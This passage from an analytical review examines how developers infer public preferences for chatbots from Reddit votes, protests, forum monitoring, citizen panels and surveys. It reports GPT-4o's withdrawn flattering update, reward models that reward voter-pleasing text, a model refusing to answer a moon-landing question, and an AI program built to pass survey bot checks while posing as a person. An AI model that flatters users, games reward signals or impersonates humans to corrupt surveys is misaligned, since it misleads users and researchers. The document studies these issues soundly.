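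Researchers were still using the dataset in 2026. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a scoring program to measure how well its models were aligned, and the Stanford team had trained that program partly on the same Reddit votes. A model could therefore score well by writing what Reddit voters like, whether or not anyone else would like it.

### What distorts the votes

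The timing rule doesn't prevent herding. Reddit displays scores, and the Stanford researchers cite evidence that a high score makes further upvotes more likely. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the first voter upvotes one and downvotes the other. If 70% of the next 100 voters upvote the first reply, 60% upvote the second, and the rest downvote, the final scores will be 42 and 20 (a comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes). The researchers suggest that engineers may want to train only on pairs with a large gap, such as one comment having twice the score of the other, because these give a stronger signal. This pair would qualify, even though the replies are equally good and the gap began with the first voter.

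An engineer who sees only the scores also can't tell how much voters disagreed. A comment with 60 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 61, and so does a comment with 560 upvotes and 500 downvotes, even though 47% of voters downvoted the second one.

Moderation also removes examples of abuse from the data. The Stanford researchers deliberately chose well-moderated forums, where volunteers delete abusive comments. They also required every comment to have a score of at least two, so readers liked even the less preferred comment in each pair on balance. A model trained on these pairs learns to tell good answers from better ones, but has few examples from which to learn to recognise cruel or dangerous ones. The researchers warn that the dataset isn't intended for reducing harm, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more accurate one.

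The choice of forums matters too. About a quarter of the comparisons come from two forums about cooking and baking, and another 11% come from Change My View, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Votes on cooking advice are a poor guide to whether a chatbot should mention a user's divorce, and the Stanford researchers found that a model trained on one forum predicts votes poorly on an unrelated one.

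### What models learn from votes

Forum votes have also helped train a major developer's models. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models compared votes from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange. The team trained a separate preference model on 800,000 pairs from each site, then tested how often each model agreed with people who had compared chatbots' answers on a public website. The Reddit model agreed with them 55.1% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 60.2% for Quora and 62.8% for Stack Exchange.

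The team therefore collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. When they added the resulting preference model to Alibaba's training process, scores on the company's internal tests rose by 4% to 8%.

These gains don't mean that the model had learned the public's values. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board agreed with chatbot users 62.9% of the time, as often as the version trained on the whole network. People who vote on mathematics answers don't represent the general public, so both versions had probably learned what good answers have in common, such as being correct and complete. With more data, the models became better at spotting deliberate errors, and the larger ones also became better at recognising correct answers, but the models did not steadily improve at predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because some subjective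 tests reward a particular style, such as longer answers. Most arguments about defaults concern questions with no right answer, where more votes helped least.

Reddit votes are less prone than survey-style ratings to one kind of bias, because people cast them outside a study. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrefPalette* that people asked for ratings may choose the answer that makes them look good. For example, someone asked to judge suggestions for a relaxing evening might approve of a nature documentary while secretly preferring *Love Island*.

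But the same research suggests that Reddit communities don't share a single set of preferences. The team trained a model to predict which comments would receive more votes in 45 communities, and examined which qualities it relied on in each. Long answers did well among historians, sarcasm did well in a forum called Malicious Compliance, and empathy did well in support groups. If an engineer trains a model on the combined votes, its manner will depend on how many pairs of comments come from each community. Choosing that mix is a decision about values, even if the engineer just downloads whatever is available.

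### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have no usable record of which replies people preferred. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose a way to train a model for such a community using only accepted replies, meaning those that stayed up and drew some response. They assume that accepted replies to similar messages resemble each other, and that a new reply is more likely to suit the community if it resembles them too.

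Their method first converts every message and reply into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For a new message, it finds the 150 most similar past messages and looks up the replies to them. It then gives each candidate reply *x* a score for how densely the past replies cluster around it:

density(x) = average of e^(−d²/2σ²) over the past replies

Here d is the distance from the candidate to a past reply, and σ sets how quickly a past reply's contribution falls with distance. A past reply at distance σ contributes 0.61 to the average, while one three times as far away contributes 0.01. The candidate with the higher density becomes the "preferred" response in a pair, and the other becomes the "rejected" one. The researchers then train a language model on these pairs, which need no human labeling, to make preferred replies more likely relative to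 rejected ones.

Gerard and Volkova tested the density scores against real votes on seven of the forums in the Stanford dataset. The scores identified the reply that readers had preferred 57% to 72% of the time, depending on the forum, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on actual votes. Density was nearly as accurate as that model on the history forum (72% against 74%) but much less accurate on the cooking forum (57% against 72%). Density was generally more accurate when one reply had won by a wide margin.

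The researchers then applied the method to support groups for people with eating disorders and to Russian-language groups that document a conflict. Three AI models compared the replies with those produced by other training methods, judging how relevant each reply was and how much it sounded like a real member of the group. They rated the density-trained model above an untrained one in 72% to 81% of comparisons, and above a model trained only to imitate the group's posts in 54% to 58%. On 200 examples that human experts also judged, the AI judges' choices matched the expert majority's 78% of the time.

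The method can produce a better reply. In one example, a user feared they were about to binge. The imitating model mostly repeated that it was sorry, while the density-trained model acknowledged how hard such moments are and suggested pausing to work out what the user needed.

However, the judges assessed replies for relevance and authenticity, not safety. In a group whose members encourage each other to skip meals, an authentic reply could be deadly. Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance is not endorsement or consent. Their method reproduces whatever a community tolerates, including misinformation, and learns nothing from people who only read or who have left. Organised groups could also manipulate it by flooding a forum. The researchers say it isn't suitable for a whole platform or for general-purpose AI, and should be used only for analysis unless there is oversight and the community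 consents.

Density also heavily favours majorities. Suppose 90% of accepted replies to a question recommend seeing a therapist and 10% recommend a self-help book, and the two groups are far apart. A typical reply recommending a therapist will have about nine times the density of a typical reply recommending the book, so it will be marked as preferred in every pair that compares them. Training would then teach the model to avoid recommending the book, even though the community accepted both kinds of reply.

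The method can rank replies even when none of them is good. In one failure the researchers describe, the conversation was about whether pharmacies could safely sell their own versions of a weight-loss drug. Density ranked a definition of the keto diet above a confused reply that at least mentioned the drug. Both were so unlike anything the community had accepted that the ranking was little better than chance, but it would still have gone into the training data.

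These results are reasonable for a method meant to help a model fit into a particular group. They would be a poor basis for a default that applies to everyone, because they measure what sounds normal among the people who stayed in that group.

### The update that flattered people

Users can also influence an AI system by complaining in public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, extremely flattering to users. Dai and colleagues report that the update caused a stir on social media, and that OpenAI withdrew it and published several statements.

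Posts are good at exposing this kind of fault because one good example is enough to start an investigation. If someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot calling a hopeless business plan genius, the company can enter the same plan and see whether it gets a similar response.

The order of events alone doesn't show how much the posts contributed to OpenAI's decision, since a company also has its own tests and direct complaints from users. It can discover a fault without a public outcry. In June 2025, according to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because more of its content was being flagged.

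Flattery is an especially awkward fault for developers who train systems on user approval. People may like being told that their plan is brilliant, even if they wouldn't want a chatbot to say so to everyone. If most users prefer the flattering answer in a comparison, training will make the system more flattering. The same users might then complain online when they see it praise other people's bad ideas. Their votes and posts would conflict, and collecting more of either wouldn't settle which the developer should follow.

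### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Four months later, in early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users began protesting within hours, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the feedback and the company restored GPT-4o as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. After cleaning, 1,482 posts from 381 accounts remained, and two researchers read them all. About 13% of the posts described relying on the model for work or other practical purposes, and 27% described emotional attachment to it. Some people had given the model a name, and some described its removal as a death. Others had built their work around its habits and found that GPT-5 disrupted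 that work.

Many people also objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also made demands about users' rights, compared with only 15% of posts with little or no such language. Lai treats this as suggestive because the first group was so small. The finding still pointed to letting users choose, a remedy OpenAI could adopt without deciding which model most people preferred.

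The numbers measure the campaign but are easily mistaken for measures of opinion. The 1,482 posts show how much people wrote under one hashtag in one language over nine days. The 381 accounts are closer to a count of people, though some may have belonged to organisations or bots. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 of the posts, or 28%, while more than half of the accounts posted only once.

Because of this concentration, the percentage of posts expressing emotional attachment doesn't show how many people felt attached. Lai found attachment in 402 posts, and the ten most active accounts posted enough to have written all of them, though they almost certainly didn't. People who preferred GPT-5 would also have had little reason to use the hashtag, as would people who had become unhealthily dependent on GPT-4o and were relieved to lose it.

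Of the protesters' 598 replies, 231 were addressed to Altman and another 60 to OpenAI. This is closer to the organised pressure on decision-makers that Blumer described than to an opinion poll. It also helps explain how a few hundred visible accounts could matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said 0.1% of daily users were using the model. This figure includes people who never post, so it is a much better guide than the hashtag to how many people still relied on the model. But GPT-4o had not been the default for six months by then. Some of its former users may have given up and left, and others may never have looked for the option. The figure also gives the same weight to someone who used GPT-4o out of habit and someone who thought of it as a close friend.

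If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, even 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people, or about 1,300 times the number of accounts in Lai's study. Whether OpenAI should have kept the model for them depends on how much that would have cost, how badly they would miss it and whether their attachment was good for them. Neither the posts nor the usage figure is enough to determine all three.

The posts were useful in August because they revealed a loss that OpenAI seems to have underestimated, and explained why people minded it, but they could not show how many people did. OpenAI had usage records that could answer part of that question, and it could have asked a random sample of users about the rest.

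### Watching a forum for changes

Protests draw attention to a problem after it has become obvious. Dai and colleagues designed a monitoring method called PuLSE to find out whether posts on r/ChatGPT could have given an earlier warning that people were becoming emotionally involved with the chatbot. They tested it on posts from the forum's first three years.

The method starts with a program that learns to describe each post as a combination of a few features. The researchers used 64 features, such as login problems or using ChatGPT as a therapist, and a language model gave them readable names. Someone then chooses which features to watch. As new posts arrive, a statistical test compares how often each chosen feature appears with how often it appeared before. The researchers set it to raise an alert when there was strong evidence of an increase of more than 5%, for example from 2% of posts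 to more than 2.1%. They limited the chance of any false alert to at most 10%, however long the test ran. A second test checks whether the features still describe the forum well. When they don't, the program learns new ones, which happened three times in the period studied.

PuLSE raised its first alert about people using ChatGPT for therapy on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the flattering update. The alert was only about therapy, though Dai and colleagues describe it as detecting a rise in emotional engagement. Only 364 of the 4,815 posts about therapy or attachment were about both, and posts about attachment were much more likely to discuss whether AI is conscious or to mention giving ChatGPT a name.

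The researchers ran the test afterwards and chose to watch therapy already knowing it had become important. A developer in 2024 would have had to choose it without that knowledge. The result also depended on how well the program had learned the feature. When the researchers used features from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert about therapy. The test would have raised an alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT at about the same time as the one about therapy, but few people would have seen a rise in gratitude as a warning sign.

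The subject was already known before the alert. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, had a section on emotional reliance and reported language that might suggest users were forming bonds with the model. Dai and colleagues also cite a *Washington Post* article about AI therapy from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. In August 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been closely tracking such uses for about a year. The alert would therefore have been more useful for measuring the subject than for discovering it. Most news coverage relied on personal stories, whereas the forum data showed that the subject was taking up a growing share of what users wrote.

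The share of forum posts about therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise faster around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though Dai and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the model caused this.

These shares are fairly close to the 1.9% of messages that OpenAI counted as emotional. The forum data had the advantage of showing a trend, which a single figure can't do. But a share can rise just because people post less about everything else. If a forum gets ten posts a day about therapy while its total falls from 500 to 250, the share doubles without any new interest in therapy. The researchers checked for this and found that changes in the forum's overall volume did not match the trends they reported.

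OpenAI's percentage must be read just as carefully, because it counts messages rather than people. Suppose every user sends 50 messages a week, 49 about work and one about being lonely. Then 2% of messages would be emotional, even though every user had sent one. A small group of people who talk to the chatbot all day could also produce that 2%.

The reaction to GPT-5 shows how much complaints can differ from usage. In the week after its release, Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT complaining about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of these posts involved emotional engagement. That fits their conclusion that usage figures understate how much emotional use matters to people, but it doesn't mean that 30% of dissatisfied users were emotionally attached. If 2% of all users were attached to GPT-4o and were about 21 times as likely as other users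 to post a complaint, they would have written 30% of the complaints.

For monitoring, r/ChatGPT has an advantage over the #Keep4o posts because no small group dominates it. The median user in the data posted once, and first-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts. A developer can reasonably use such a forum to decide what to investigate, as long as someone then checks whether any change seen there is also happening among users who don't post.

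### Reactions to new models

A larger study of Reddit shows what can go wrong when the mix of people posting changes. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI chatbots, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to classify each post that mentioned only one AI system as positive, negative or neutral towards it. On 150 posts that people had also labelled, the model's accuracy score was 0.82 out of 1.

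Overall, 38% of the posts were negative and 20% were positive. These percentages don't measure how many people disliked or liked chatbots, because people have more reason to post when a chatbot breaks than when it works as usual. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's products rose from 27% to 46% over the period, while ChatGPT's user base grew enormously. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say their results reflect these online communities, not public opinion in general.

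The researchers then compared posts from before and after each release. Around the GPT-5 release, the share of negative posts rose by 10 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. People complained about losing GPT-4o and about broken writing and coding routines, which fits Lai's finding that users had both practical and emotional reasons to object. These complaints became less common after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The researchers call this a partial recovery, since people mostly stopped protesting without becoming enthusiastic.

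Reading what people complained about was often more useful than measuring their tone. After GPT-4o's launch in 2024, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19 percentage points, the largest increase in the study. Users had watched a demonstration of live voice and video features and couldn't understand why they didn't have them yet. OpenAI could have acted on that complaint by announcing only what was ready, without knowing how many people were disappointed. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend this, along with keeping established models available during transitions where possible.

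The most negative shift in the study followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The negative share of posts rose by 16 percentage points and the positive share fell by eight. But the number of posts rose from 119 to 2,253. Even if the earlier posters had kept posting at the same rate, they would have written only about 5% of the later posts, so the comparison was mostly between two different groups of people and can't show that anyone changed their mind. Some of the newcomers objected to censorship, but many were annoyed that DeepSeek's servers couldn't cope with the demand for R1. A developer who looked only at the sentiment scores would have mistaken the effects of that demand for growing dislike of the model.

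## Do surveys and citizen panels on AI do better?

A developer can recruit people and ask them all the same questions instead of collecting social-media posts. Each person counts once, and nobody has to guess people's opinions from the tone of their posts. But the people recruited may still differ from the public, and somebody has to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

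In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the country by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that new rules couldn't bring about, such as having the AI report crimes.

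Software then sorted the participants into two groups of people who tended to vote alike, and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, so statements needed far more than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72 and narrowly missed the cutoff. But the cutoff was a result of matching the length of Anthropic's constitution, and it didn't protect minorities too small to form a group.

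About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two research models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked if the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

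The researchers also gave both models questions from political surveys. The public model's answers were two to three points less representative of Americans' opinions than the other model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had voted for an impartial chatbot, so a developer who trained a chatbot to express the political opinions they posted on social media would have gone against their choice.

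### Ranking responses for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 requests that people might make to a chatbot and might reasonably disagree about. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices.

To compare these choices with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. That figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case guessing would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

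The 80% may overstate support for the Spec. The model that applied it had trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured responses that people like even where the Spec doesn't clearly require them. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced more or less agreement.

OpenAI's researchers, partly with a model's help, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Some clarified ambiguous wording, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals in the September 2025 Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

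Staff in the internal review weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as whether looser rules would allow political persuasion on a mass scale. OpenAI also notes that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. These are good reasons not to treat a first reaction as a decision. But OpenAI didn't explain the risks to the participants and ask them again, so we can't tell whether it was overruling their considered view. It didn't check the final proposals with them either.

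### The reasons behind the rankings

Participants also rated possible criteria for a good response, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results for OpenAI as a dataset of 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria show conflicts that a ranking would hide. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context.

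The researchers combined the criteria into a score for each response. A criterion that the response meets adds this amount, before a final adjustment to a common scale:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated at 4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that only its writer saw, and rated at 10, contributes 10. One enthusiast can therefore outweigh 16 people who mildly agree. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim this formula is the best, and they published the ratings so others could try alternatives.

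In a test of the scores, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, but the scores matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs. The scores predicted the average better than individual choices because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. A default chosen this way could therefore fit the crowd's average and still displease many of its members. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare OpenAI's models, and recommend using the scores mainly for diagnosis and research.

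### When people agree on a word

Participants in the Anthropic exercise seemed to agree on most statements. For the median statement, the gap between the "agree" and "disagree" shares was 75 percentage points. But people who support the same statement can mean different things by it.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. Among those who explained what they meant by truth, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, others wanted the expert consensus, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems suppressed. One answer about a fringe medical theory can't satisfy all of them.

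On other subjects, people disagreed openly. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't and 22 had mixed feelings. On guardrails, 106 were in favour and 38 against. Many people attached conditions, such as "unless explicitly requested", which a ranking of two responses can't record.

These written answers have some of the same weaknesses as posts. Only 2% of people asked for privacy, though more may care about it. The answers averaged 40 words, and two people who classified a sample of them by value agreed only moderately. Written answers are better for finding out which values to ask about than for counting how many people want each one.

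Shared wording can also hide disagreement between countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which people broadly agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. Participants in Nigeria took "accessible" to mean good output, while those in Japan and Germany took it to mean personalisation.

None of these exercises was the kind of deliberative panel Fishkin recommends. Polis let people react to each other's statements, but neither company had participants hear from experts and discuss the trade-offs together before answering, so the results are closer to first impressions than to considered judgements.

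### Do posts and surveys agree about AI?

All the exercises so far asked how AI should behave. Surveys of what people think about AI in general allow a more direct comparison with social media. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, all based on probability samples. All five found more negative views than positive.

Among studies of posts, the work of Rahimzadeh and colleagues on Reddit forums about chatbots is the closest match. The table compares it with two of the surveys. The last column includes only people and posts that were either negative or positive.

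| Source | Negative | Positive | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 85% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026: more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 62% |
| Reddit posts, 2022–2025: tone towards an AI system | 38% | 20% | 66% |

The posts and the surveys agree on the direction, but not always on the size. Reddit is close to Quinnipiac's figure and far from Pew's, so someone could argue either that posts track public opinion or that they don't by choosing which survey to cite.

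Neither comparison is a fair test. The Reddit posts could come from anywhere in the world, most were from earlier years, and one person could write many of them. They were about particular products, while the surveys covered AI in general. A neutral post may just be a question about resetting a password, whereas the 37% who chose Pew's middle answer said they were as concerned as excited.

People can also be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, and 70% agreed that they were worried about the risks, so at least 47% agreed with both. A social-media post by one of them might express only whichever feeling was stronger that day.

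The trends in posts and surveys diverge more clearly. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share of Reddit posts about Anthropic's products rose from about 20% to 35%, while the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. In Pew's surveys, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Both trends can be accurate, because people may like a product and fear the technology. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more Americans were using chatbots even though views of AI leaned negative, including among younger adults. A developer that relied on posts about its own product could easily miss the public's wider concern about AI.

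In an older comparison, English-language tweets about AI tools up to March 2023 were positive overall, while Pew's 2021 survey had already found more concern than excitement. Sentiment software may explain part of such differences. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several ready-made sentiment programs on tweets about ChatGPT and found that none agreed well enough with human labels to be usable.

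A fairer test would compare American posts about one narrow claim with an American survey from the same month. Data centres would be a good subject. *The Infrastructure Divide* reports a Pew finding that 39% of Americans think data centres harm the environment and 4% think they help it. The other 57% gave neither answer, and a study of posts would probably miss most of them.

*Memes > Doom*, an analysis of 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI, describes such content as an early sign of views that later appear in polls, though it overrepresents the "chronically online". Researchers could test whether posts predict polls by recording a change in posts and publishing a prediction before the next survey.

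### Concern and priority

Posts and surveys also differ in the subjects they cover. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Dai and colleagues found that under 2% of posts on r/ChatGPT discussed existential threats or societal collapse.

This is partly because the pollsters asked about survival, while people on the forum chose their own subjects. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* reports that ethics was not prominent in a large Reddit study of trust in AI. The researchers caution that this may just reflect how people communicate on social media.

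But a survey can make a concern look more pressing than it is. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new political organisation. Voters in both parties wanted the public to decide AI's future, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. So developers who ask how many people have a concern should also ask how much it matters to them compared with other issues.

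### Who is missing from surveys

Surveys leave people out as well. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and the Anthropic exercise excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. Researchers can count the people such rules exclude, but they can't learn what those people think from the remaining answers. To find out, they would have to survey those people separately, in their own language or with a fuller introduction to AI.

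Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, have a less visible problem. Roser cites one in which a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to a probability sample and found 3%. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, explain that opt-in panels aren't drawn from a list of the population, so researchers can't work out each person's chance of being included. Quotas can make a panel match the census but, as with social-media posts, that may not be enough.

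Probability samples suffer from refusals. Druckman and colleagues report that the response rate of the General Social Survey fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. For the American National Election Studies it fell from 70% to 33%, and telephone surveys often average below 10%. A low rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong, because the error also depends on how different the missing people are:

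error = (share who didn't respond) × (support among respondents − support among non-respondents)

If 90% of people don't respond to a survey and their support for a proposal is ten points lower than respondents' support, the survey overestimates support by nine points. An error that large couldn't reverse Pew's finding of 52% to 9%, but it could easily reverse a result on a default that divides people evenly. Researchers know the nonresponse rate exactly, but they can estimate the gap in support only with outside information, such as official records or a follow-up survey of people who refused. In 2024 the American National Election Studies missed the presidential vote by about 5.7 points, and opt-in surveys generally did as well or better.

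Even so, opt-in panels have an important advantage over posts for questions about a chatbot's defaults. People usually join panels to earn money from surveys on many subjects, so their opinion of chatbots probably has little effect on whether they are included. People who post about chatbots often do so because of their opinion of them.

Pay can affect who takes part. One recent survey paid a dollar for a task that took about eight minutes, or roughly $7.30 an hour. Researchers can measure the effect of pay by randomly offering people different amounts, but this won't reveal the views of those who would refuse any offer.

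Researchers can measure the effect of question wording more easily, by giving two random halves of a sample different versions and comparing the answers. This shows how much the wording matters, but not whether Pew's question or Quinnipiac's better captures what Americans think.

### AI programs that answer surveys

Survey companies use trick questions to catch bots and inattentive people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks while pretending to be a person with a consistent background. He also found that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. He thinks surveys that recruit people through randomly chosen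 addresses are probably immune, because a program can't volunteer for them.

That experiment showed that the fraud is possible but did not show that it is common. In a letter published by ResearchDMR, survey researchers object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that monitors accounts over time.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, estimated how often AI programs answer online surveys. Their detection tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person. On seven online platforms, the flagged share ranged from 6% on Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, to 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If the tests catch every AI program and the false alarm rate is the same online, the true share on Prolific is (6 −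 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 4%. With only 200 respondents, even that 4% could be due to chance.

A study by Prolific staff and outside academics found fewer fake responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detector. The two studies' estimates differ, but both found that the rate of fake responses depends heavily on the platform.

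A count based on detection tests leaves out any program the tests miss. Zhang and colleagues' tests never detected a program built by one expert who knew the tests in advance. Each run cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1, so the researchers reasonably conclude that the program couldn't make money. But someone trying to change the result wouldn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 fake answers would cost about $324, although the buyer would also need to get 52 accounts into the sample. AI companies and their opponents could easily afford that for a survey on chatbots' defaults.

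People who fake survey answers may be a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people buy and sell worker accounts and share advice on getting into paid surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

Real participants also use chatbots to write their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of people on Prolific said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have been using AI. Researchers who see only the final text can't tell whether a chatbot polished someone's opinion or supplied it. If it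 supplied the opinion, surveys could feed a chatbot's default views back to its developer, as AI-written posts could.
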